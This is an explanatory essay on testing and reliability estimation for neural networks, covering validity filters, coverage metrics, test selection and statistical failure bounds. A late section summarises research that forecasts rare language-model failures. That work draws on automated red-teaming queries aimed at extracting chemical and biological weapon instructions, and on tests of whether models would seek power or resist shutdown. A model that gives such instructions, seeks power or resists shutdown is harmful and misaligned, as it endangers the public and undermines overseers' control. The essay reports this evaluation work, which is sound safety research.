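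A valid image can also be a bad test because its label may be wrong. The generators alter an image with a known label and reuse that label for the result. When Sinvad altered pictures of the house number 5, people accepted 90% of the results as house numbers but read a 5 in only 9% of those. If the network reads one of the others as a 1, it may well be right, but the test will still count as a failure. Averaged over the five generators, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label.

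### What the filter throws away

Most of the wrong rejections occur because Dola and colleagues treat an input as valid only if it comes from the distribution of the training data. A snow-covered road sign has a correct label and appears every winter, but an autoencoder trained on photographs from a mild city will probably reconstruct it badly, so the validity check would reject it.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures of signs, 100 of them under snow, and the network misreads 90 of the snowy signs and 18 of the rest. Without a filter, the team sees 108 failures and can easily see that most involve snow. If a filter discards the snowy pictures, the team sees 18 failures in 900 tests, a rate of 2%, and has no evidence that snow is a problem.

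There is still a reasonable case for filtering out unfamiliar test inputs. A classifier's accuracy is not guaranteed outside its training distribution, so failures there are unsurprising, and developers who have to inspect hundreds of meaningless images may give up on the testing tool. Filtering makes sense if the goal is to measure how well the network learned the task defined by its training data, or if another component will keep unfamiliar inputs away from the network in production. But a filtered test suite provides no evidence of how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

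### High density does not mean familiar

A better generative model would not necessarily fix the filter, because the score can be misleading. Generative models usually score an input by its density, which is high where the model predicts many examples. Dola and colleagues warn that a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles can give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. They chose datasets for which this does not happen. Nalisnick and colleagues had reported the effect in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019).

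Part of the trouble is that a density is a probability per unit of whatever one measures, so it changes with the choice of measurement. Suppose the heights $h$ of signs in a set of photographs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the full height of the picture. Every height then has density 1, and no sign is more typical than another. Now describe the same signs by $a=h^2$, which is proportional to their area. The density becomes

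$$p(a)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{a}}=\frac{1}{2h}$$

A sign of height 0.1 now has density 5, and a sign that fills the picture has density 0.5. A filter that discards signs with density below 0.8 keeps every sign if it uses heights, but discards every sign taller than 0.625 if it uses areas. Both densities are exactly correct for the same photographs, so more training data would not settle which filter to use. Le Lan and Dinh made the general argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021).

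Images add a second difficulty because they have so many pixels, 784 even for a handwritten digit in MNIST. If each pixel in a collection of pictures that size varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve, the picture with the highest density is plain grey, with about $e^{392}$ times the density of a typical picture. Yet a plain grey picture will practically never occur, because there are vastly more ways for the pixels to vary than for all of them to be mid-grey. A density filter for this collection would therefore rate a camera's view of thick fog as an excellent example. Images of house numbers may score highly for a similar reason, since Nalisnick and colleagues linked their high scores to pixel values that vary less than those in CIFAR-10.

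### Trading variety for realism

A tester can also restrict the generator itself. In many image generators, a list of numbers $w$, the latent code, determines the picture. Truncation moves the code towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w'=\bar{w}+\psi\,(w-\bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi=1$ leaves the code unchanged, and $\psi=0.6$ moves it 40% closer to the average. Lowering $\psi$ usually makes the pictures more realistic and more alike.

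Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how latent regularization affects the generated tests. Their main method mixes the latent codes of two classes until the network's prediction changes. Two assessors then judged whether each generated image was still a valid example of its original class. The researchers measured variety as the average perceptual difference between pairs of accepted images.

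| Dataset | Accepted, no truncation | Accepted, $\psi=0.6$ | Variety, no truncation | Variety, $\psi=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44% | 80% | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Clothes | 92% | 96% | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68% | 0.424 | 0.383 |

Each percentage comes from about 25 pictures, so the small gain for clothes could easily be chance. The gain for handwritten digits was larger, from 11 accepted pictures to 20.

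Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which lowers $\psi$ for each picture only as far as necessary. On handwritten digits it did better than no truncation on both measures, with 60% accepted and a variety of 0.252. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. Choosing $\psi$ carefully can therefore reduce the tradeoff between validity and variety on some data. But truncation still raises the share of valid tests by moving them towards the average of what the generator has learned, and so away from unusual inputs such as a snow-covered sign.

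### Asking for a stated condition

If filters might remove unusual conditions, an engineer can name a condition and request pictures of it. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this from written requirements. One requirement, based on the Virginia driving code, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network must not accelerate. The first half, called the precondition, describes the scene, and the second half, the postcondition, serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label each generated picture.

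The tool first labels the training images with terms from the requirements, such as "in the same lane". It selects the images that meet a precondition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a general-purpose image generator. It then generates new scenes with the fine-tuned model, runs the network on them, and checks the postcondition. For the driving requirements, the training images came from a camera on a simulated car.

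Across 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and driving, automatic classifiers classified 91.9% of the generated images as meeting their requirement's precondition. The tests produced failures for 17 of the requirements. The driving network, for instance, often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but the researchers found that the light in these images was usually far away. They suggest that a developer might respond by adding a distance to the requirement, so a failed test can also reveal a problem with the requirement itself.

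Another driving requirement shows how much the method depends on what the generator can draw. If the light is green and there is no vehicle within 10 metres in the lane ahead, the network must accelerate. The researchers examined 30 failures. In all of them, the generator had drawn a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The researchers then removed from the fine-tuning data any pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, and generated 1,000 new tests. Only one failed, and its picture did not meet the precondition either.

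Fine-tuning also needs training images that show the condition. The condition can be rare, and for some requirements the team had fewer than 300 images. But if the training data contain no wildfire smoke, an engineer can't fine-tune the model to generate smoky driving scenes. She could prompt Flux without fine-tuning, but when Mozumder and colleagues did that for driving scenes, Flux shifted the camera's viewpoint and drew cars going the wrong way. A network tested on such images might fail because of the odd viewpoint rather than the smoke.

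Even for conditions in the training data, the generated pictures had nearly the same mix of features as the training pictures that met the precondition. The researchers wanted this because it keeps the tests representative of the data, but it also means that if every car in the training data that stops within 10 metres is seen in daylight, the generated ones will probably be too. Requirements-based generation is good at producing more examples of a rare condition if someone has thought of it and the training data include it.

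### Counting neurons

Developers need a way to decide when they have tested enough. For ordinary programs, they often measure the share of statements that their tests run, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

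Dola and colleagues show that invalid tests can raise neuron coverage. In one of their digit-recognition networks, a hundred valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding a hundred invalid tests raised the count to 42, or 0.808. A program can send invalid inputs to separate error-handling code, but a network uses largely the same neurons for all inputs. In their comparisons over several networks, generators and coverage measures, the invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones 72% of the time, so optimizing a generator for coverage does not steer it away from invalid tests.

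Finer measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts a neuron's outputs above the highest or below the lowest value it produced on the training data. This measure gives credit for unfamiliar inputs but doesn't distinguish a snow-covered sign from random noise.

Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024), in *DeepKnowledge*, tried to count only neurons that matter for unfamiliar data. They run the network on its training images and on a second, out-of-distribution dataset, and record which neuron responds most strongly to each image. They then select neurons whose pattern of responses changes little between the two datasets and that respond to more of the new images than the old ones. Each selected neuron's outputs fall into two to five clusters. The coverage score is the share of combinations of clusters that the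 tests reach:

$$\text{TKC}=\frac{\text{combinations reached by at least one test}}{\text{all combinations}}$$

The score depends heavily on choices unrelated to how thorough the tests are. With 14 neurons selected in one CIFAR-10 network, the standard test set covered 82.69% of the combinations. With 73 neurons, it covered 0.62%, because the number of combinations grew from about a hundred to as many as 1.9 million. For a small digit network, using handwritten letters instead of pictures of clothes as the second dataset raised the score from 30.23% to 71.43%. Within each comparison, the network and the tests stayed the same.

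To support the score's usefulness, Missaoui and colleagues added adversarial images, which are slightly altered to fool the network. For one digit network, the score rose from 37.39% to about 51%. Adding tests can never lower the score, so a rise alone means little, but this one was much larger than the two points added by the last quarter of the ordinary test set. The score therefore seems to respond to unfamiliar patterns of activity, but the experiment does not show that a suite with a higher score finds more faults, or that a network tested with such a suite fails less often in use.

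In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on coverage. They write that coverage-guided testing is based on the assumption that greater coverage makes errors more likely to appear, and they list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

### Counting conditions

Engineers can instead count conditions in the world, such as the weather, the time of day and the type of road. These are easier to interpret than neurons, but their combinations multiply quickly. With 20 conditions that can each take 5 values, the number of full combinations is

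$$5^{20}=95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625$$

or about 95 trillion. At a thousand tests per second, running them all would take around 3,000 years.

A common compromise is to cover every pair of values. There are 190 ways to choose two conditions out of 20, and each pair of conditions has 25 combinations of values:

$$\binom{20}{2}\times 5^2=190\times 25=4{,}750$$

A single test covers 190 of these pairs of values, one for each pair of conditions, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. With 20 conditions some repetition is unavoidable and the true minimum is higher, but 45 tests are enough. Pairwise testing therefore needs few tests, and it will trigger any fault that needs no more than two conditions, unless the other conditions mask it. It can miss a fault that needs three, because the suite may include snow at night, snow on a bend and a bend at night without including snow on a bend at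 night. There are 142,500 combinations of three values, and 45 tests can cover at most 36% of them.

Covering a combination of conditions once leaves many of its variations untested. One picture of a snowy sign at night counts as full coverage of snow and night together, although snow can hide any part of the sign.

The more basic limit is that coverage counts only the conditions on the list. Suppose the engineers cover all 4,750 pairs and report 100%, but nobody listed smoke, and all the tests took place in clear air. If smoke had been a twenty-first condition with 5 levels, including clear air, there would have been 5,250 pairs. The same tests would have covered the original 4,750 plus the 100 that combine clear air with a value of another condition, for a score of 92%. The score therefore depends on the list as well as the tests, and nobody can calculate this correction for a condition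 that nobody has listed.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Developers who generate test inputs and measure their coverage can end up with far more inputs than they can label. They can use test-selection metrics to choose which ones to send to human experts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 of these metrics on images, film reviews and Android apps, in 1,640 experimental scenarios. They used each metric to select 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs from a large pool, then measured how many errors the selected inputs exposed, how well they estimated the network's accuracy on the whole pool, and how much the network improved after retraining on them.

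For classifiers, the best metric for finding errors was distance-based surprise adequacy, which selects the inputs whose activations in the network are furthest from those of the training data. On average, the network misclassified 105 of the 125 inputs selected this way, compared with about 16 when inputs were selected at random.

Neuron coverage had no consistent advantage over random selection. For networks that predict a steering angle, suites chosen for neuron coverage contained an average of 66 errors, compared with 38 for random suites. For classifiers, they contained about 9, fewer than random suites did. On one network that judged film reviews, they averaged less than one error, compared with 18 for random suites. These results don't rule out that coverage is useful for some kinds of network, but a high coverage score alone is poor evidence that a suite will expose faults.

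The metric that found the most errors was the worst at estimating a classifier's accuracy, missing by 73 percentage points on average. On a pool of partly corrupted digits, for example, the network was right 92% of the time, but the accuracy estimated from the chosen inputs was about 6%. A method that looks for errors can be expected to underestimate accuracy, which is harmless as long as nobody reads the result as a failure rate. Retraining classifiers on these inputs also lowered their accuracy slightly on average, so the inputs that expose the most errors are not necessarily the best for repairing a network.

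Random selection gave the best estimates for classifiers, with an average error of 2 points, and outperformed all four metrics designed for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of the metrics changed little when they shifted the data in ways such as adding corruption, adversarial changes or newer apps.

However, the estimates apply to the pool the inputs come from, and Zhang and colleagues made most of the shifted pools by combining equal numbers of familiar and shifted inputs. If production contains a different mix, the network's accuracy there can differ too, just as the sign reader's accuracy differed between the city and the mountains.

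## From passed tests to a failure rate

A tester who picks inputs at random from the operational profile can use a run of passes to set an upper limit on the network's failure probability. If the network fails on a random input with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 1 in 1,000, a run of 10,000 passes would happen about once in 22,000 attempts, so a tester who sees such a run can reasonably conclude that $p$ is lower.

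The usual convention is to reject every value of $p$ that would make the run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 passes, the bound is about 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 29,960 passes with no failures.

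A network that fails more often than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that this particular network meets the bound also depends on how reliable it was likely to be before testing, so that probability need not be 95%.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, so the tester needs about 47,400 tests for the same claim. Many teams would rather repair the network and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) recounts a 1997 argument that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing. In one such calculation, a claim that needs 4,602 demands with no failures needs 9,229 in total if one of them fails. The caution seems justified for neural networks, because retraining changes parameters that the network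 also uses for inputs it already got right.

A poor test oracle also weakens the bound. If the oracle detects only a share $q$ of failures, a run with no detected failures limits $qp$ rather than $p$, so the bound on $p$ becomes $3/(qn)$. A set of metamorphic relations that catches half of all failures doubles the bound. In the climb-time example, the rule caught no failures, so no number of passes would have given a bound.

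Guerriero, in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, tested two automatic oracles on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's true failure rate was about 4%. One oracle, built from rules about the task, the training data and the network's behaviour, gave an estimate of 7.7% because it rejected some correct answers. The other, a majority vote among three networks, gave an estimate of 1.4%, presumably because the networks often made the same mistake.

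The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 30,000 in 50 minutes, but successive pictures show nearly the same scene. If the network gets every picture in each run of 100 either right or wrong together, the tester effectively has only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

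*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when the earlier evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can reduce a cautious tester's confidence. A reliable system would probably produce a long run of passes, but so would a mediocre one whose failures come in clumps and which hasn't reached a clump yet.

### Tests chosen by a search

Suppose the swarm search tries 30,000 altered flights on the aircraft wing model and finds no violation. The team still can't claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, even if the rules catch every error. The derivation raises $1-p$ to the power $n$, which is correct only if each test has the same chance of failing as a real demand. But the search chooses each input based on earlier results, and nobody knows how often inputs like these occur in flight.

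A bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 40, but this kind of inference needs a continuous system and an identifiable stress factor. Software normally has neither, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, so passing a search for the worst inputs does not necessarily count for more than passing random tests. They regard stress testing as much more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability.

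Neural networks are a mixed case. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network described earlier fell steadily as the photographs got brighter, so brightness behaved like a load on a bridge. But a network that classifies very bright photographs accurately may still fail on blurred ones, and a search that varied only brightness would miss those failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser searching for a language model's failures can find one so rare that it would never come up in practice, and can miss common failures if it searches the wrong kind of input.

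### Conditions the tests never sampled

Now suppose the tests were random and independent, but a fraction $e$ of production inputs comes from conditions that the tests never sampled. The failure probability is then a mixture of two rates:

$$\text{pfd}=(1-e)\,p_{\text{seen}}+e\,p_{\text{unseen}}\;\le\;(1-e)\,p+e$$

The tests show that $p_{\text{seen}}$ is at most $p$. They place no limit on $p_{\text{unseen}}$, so without further assumptions the tester has to allow that it could be as high as 1. The table uses a bound of 1 in 10,000 for the tested conditions.

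| Share of inputs from untested conditions | Bound on failure probability | Passes that would give this bound with no untested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 29,960 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 14,980 |
| 0.1% | 0.0011 | 2,720 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 295 |
| 10% | 0.1001 | 28 |

If 1% of inputs come from untested conditions, the bound is about a hundred times worse, and a team that ran nearly 30,000 tests can claim no more than a team that ran 295 under the right conditions. More tests in the conditions already tested hardly help, because the bound would still be 0.01 even if $p_{\text{seen}}$ were known to be zero.

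The bound is pessimistic because few networks fail on every unfamiliar input. If the team had reason to believe that the network fails on at most a fifth of these inputs, the bound for $e$ = 1% would drop from 0.0101 to 0.0021. But that belief would have to be based on tests under the missing conditions or on an assumption about how the network behaves there. The team also needs a value for $e$, which it can't estimate from the tests because they contain none of the inputs that $e$ counts.

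### Reweighting the results

If the tests did sample every condition but in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct for this. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a test uses input $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$\text{pfd}=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{N(x)\neq f(x)\}\,\frac{O_p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the tests, in which each failure counts $O_p(x)/q(x)$ times. Suppose the team runs 10,000 random tests in the mild city on the sign reader that misreads every snowy sign, before sending the car to the mountains. Snow covers 1% of signs in the city, so about 100 of the tests show snowy signs. Snow covers 40% of signs in the mountains, so each of the 100 failures counts 40 times. The estimated failure rate in the mountains is 100 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.40, which is correct.

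The correction makes the estimate less precise. With only 100 city tests, there is a 37% chance that none shows a snowy sign, which makes the estimate zero. There is an 8% chance that three or more do, which makes the estimate greater than 1, an impossible value for a probability. When all tests pass, the tester can multiply the ordinary bound by the largest ratio, here 40. A bound of 1 in 10,000 for the mountains would therefore require about 1.2 million passes in the city.

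If it never snows in the city, the method fails. The ratio for snowy signs is 0.40 divided by zero, and the tests contain no snowy signs to weight. The weighted estimate will be zero however many tests the team runs, but the true failure probability in the mountains is 0.40. The tester can use only the mixture bound, with $e$ = 0.40.

Reweighting also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it cannot correct for concept shift. For images, the tester has to estimate both the test and production densities. Their ratio avoids the earlier problem with heights and areas, because changing how inputs are measured multiplies both densities by the same factor. The ratio is hardest to estimate where the test density is close to zero, which is also where a single failure can have a very large weight.

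Testers can use the same arithmetic to get a more precise estimate by choosing the proportions themselves. Suppose 1% of signs are snowy, and the network fails on half of those and on no others, so its failure probability is 0.005. An estimate from 1,000 random tests will typically be off by about 0.0022. If the testers instead take 500 snowy signs and 500 others, and weight the two failure rates by 1% and 99%, the typical error falls to about 0.0002. This method concentrates on the hard cases, as a fault-seeking search does, but the testers know the probability of picking each case and can correct for the bias.

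Two methods estimate a neural network's accuracy from a labelled sample of its operational data. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that selects a small, representative set of unlabelled inputs for people to label. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes one that uses clues about which inputs the network is likely to misclassify, so that the sample exposes many failures while the estimate remains unbiased. Because the samples come from past operation, both methods can estimate accuracy only for conditions that have already occurred.

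### How far testing can reach

A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is not especially low for a system that handles many demands. At ten images a second, it would mean an error about every 17 minutes, although a single misread image need not cause an accident. Safety requirements are often far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They defend this as reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

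In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A single copy failing at that rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too little evidence for a good estimate of the failure rate.

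Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If an input arrived once a month and took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian tester starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. For a tester who starts with no opinion and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

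$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t+t_0}$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. A tester could give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours only after watching it run for a billion hours without a failure.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Domain-aware testing partly avoids this problem, since a search can find a rare fault much sooner than random use would. But the failure estimate depends on a random sample, which such a search doesn't provide.

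The best-known calculation for self-driving cars uses the 3/$n$ bound. Accidents on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its developers need about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that such demonstrations would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Fleets have grown a great deal since then, but developers also update the software as the miles accumulate, and older miles are weaker evidence about a newer version.

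The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) meant this, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* they complained that other writers had credited them with hard limits, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests feasible, but they note that the doubt is then about whether the simulator and the oracle are trustworthy. If the simulator used to test a neural network never draws smoke, the network remains untested on smoke even after a billion runs.

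*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have simulated it, or built in a simple backup that they can verify separately. A Bayesian can include this evidence in the prior, but a full prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has evidence that detailed. When tests produce few failures, the assumptions used to fill in the rest of the prior can determine the estimated failure rate.

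In conservative Bayesian inference, the tester states only what she can defend and then assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask for a goal $\varepsilon$, such as one death per 10 billion miles, and the tester's confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets it. Many priors fit these two numbers. If the tests produce no failures, the least favourable one puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the rate $p$ that the tester wants to rule out. In other words, a good car is only as good as it has to be, and a bad car is so close to acceptable that tests have trouble exposing it. The confidence after $n$ failure-free miles is then

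$$c=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives, to a close approximation,

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

Suppose the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that the car at least matches human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a death if $\theta$ is 90%. If $\theta$ is 10%, it needs 476 million, well over the classical 275 million. The same formula applies to demands on a network. If the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and the claim is 1 in 10,000, a tester who starts out 90% confident that the network meets the goal needs about 8,300 passes, and one who starts out 10% confident needs about 57,100.

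The first case needs fewer miles because of the prior. A tester who is 90% confident before the first mile needs only a little more evidence to reach 95%, and if she started at 95% she would need no miles at all. The result therefore depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. But they consider it an unsolved problem to support priors strong enough for the reliability that people want from self-driving cars. Their method also cannot support a claim better than the goal, and the number of miles required grows without limit as $p$ approaches $\varepsilon$.

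Conventional software has a further advantage, because a small program might contain no faults at all. A tester who can justify assigning some probability to this will gain confidence quickly from a record without failures. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that the same applies to neural networks. They think a perfect network is unlikely for any real-world task because failures are so easy to find.

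Assuming less about the failure rate before testing can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad considered a tester who wants a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. If she treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing, she needs 4,602 demands without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and took the worst case within each range. She then needs 46,861. In this example, about nine-tenths of the testing makes up for not assuming the exact shape of the prior.

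Conservative inference is still vulnerable to distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues assume that the road tests statistically match the expected use of the car. If production includes untested conditions, the mixture bound also applies to their result, unless the prior evidence covers those conditions.

### Estimating reliability cell by cell

Random testing treats the network as a black box and gives one result per input. A tester can learn more from each labelled example by also checking the inputs around it. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for classifiers based on this idea.

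They first divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so they assume that everything inside it has the same correct label. Next they estimate the share of use that falls in each cell, $Op_i$, by smoothing the distribution of the available data. They then sample inputs inside the cell and measure how often the network gives the wrong label, $\lambda_i$. The failure probability is the weighted sum

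$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

A demonstration with points on a square used 62,500 cells. The network misclassified 1.8% of the held-out points, but the method put its failure probability at 0.49%. The method can also give a higher figure than the held-out test. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the held-out error was 2.35% and the estimate was 3.65%. For CIFAR-10, the estimate rose to 23.4%, compared with a held-out error of 8.5%, because the network often changed its answer when the researchers altered a photograph slightly.

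The image estimates needed shortcuts because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Ten divisions along each of 16 dimensions would make 10 quadrillion cells, and a photograph has thousands of dimensions. The team therefore used an autoencoder to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and checked only the most heavily used cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At nearly seven seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 run amounts to about 43 hours of computing. These estimates also had no confidence bounds.

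Zhao and colleagues suggest checking enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and setting the failure rate in all the others to 1. This is the mixture bound with $e$ = 1%, so the team can't claim a failure probability below about 0.01, however precisely it measures the checked cells. Alternatively, they suggest giving the unchecked cells an average rate from the checked ones. This lowers the estimate, but it assumes that the network does about as well on rare inputs as on common ones.

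Another difficulty is that cells with no data have no labels. In the demonstration, the team treated the network's most frequent answer in such a cell as the correct one. If the network calls every input in the cell a 40 sign when they are all 60 signs, the method will record a failure rate of zero. The assumption breaks down in regions where the network does worse than random guessing, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and those are the regions where a reliability estimate most needs to be accurate. The team suggests that people may have to label inputs there.

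The method does have one practical advantage in production, because estimating the weights $Op_i$ doesn't require labels. An operator can re-estimate them from production inputs and update the total. If the car moves to the mountains, for example, the cells with snowy signs gain weight. The update helps as long as the team has measured the network's failure rate in those cells.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

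A language model may answer billions of queries after release, but an evaluation typically covers only hundreds or thousands. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 3/$n$ bound still allows up to 3 million failures in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures that had not yet appeared in any test.

Jones and colleagues use the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same query. A model that refuses a query once may still give a harmful answer to it once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is more informative than a pass or fail, because two queries that both passed can have very different chances of failing.

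The forecast relies on a regularity in the worst queries. Imagine that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. In symbols, with $Q(n)$ as the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the method fits a straight line:

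$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)=\alpha+\beta\ln n$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the evaluation and extend it. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line under fairly general conditions, though not for every distribution.

The researchers tested the forecasts by having a model write 100,000 queries that tried to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small set of queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a larger set would be, then compared the forecast with the actual result. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted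 a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. But the questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

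These results are useful to a developer deciding whether a model needs more work before release. However, they are estimates, not upper bounds, and a factor of ten is a large margin of error when the failure is dangerous. The largest deployments in the experiments were also only about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate further than anyone has checked.

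The forecasts also require that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. Developers can make it more plausible by drawing their test queries from past use or from a small trial release. But people who try to extract dangerous instructions adapt to the model, and once someone invents a new way of asking, the worst queries may no longer follow the line fitted to the test queries.

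## Why test results do not settle behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An error bound from random tests applies only to the distribution those tests came from. To claim anything about other inputs, an engineer needs an assumption that connects them to the tested inputs. Without one, two networks can pass all the same tests and still give different outputs on those other inputs.

Suppose engineers test a wing-temperature network, $N_1$, in outside air from −40 °C to 10 °C, and it predicts the skin temperature correctly every time. Now consider a second network, $N_2$, whose output at air temperature $x$ is

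$$N_2(x)=N_1(x)+c\,\max(0,\,x-10)^2$$

With $c$ = 0.02, the two networks make the same predictions at all air temperatures up to 10 °C, but their predictions differ by 2 °C at 20 °C and by 18 °C at 40 °C. Increasing $c$ can make these differences arbitrarily large. If the prediction of $N_1$ rises with air temperature, the prediction of $N_2$ does too, so testing for that rule cannot distinguish them either. The two networks therefore have identical test results, although at most one of them is right at 40 °C.

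In practice, ordinary training easily produces such pairs, even though nobody builds networks by adding a squared term to an existing one.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

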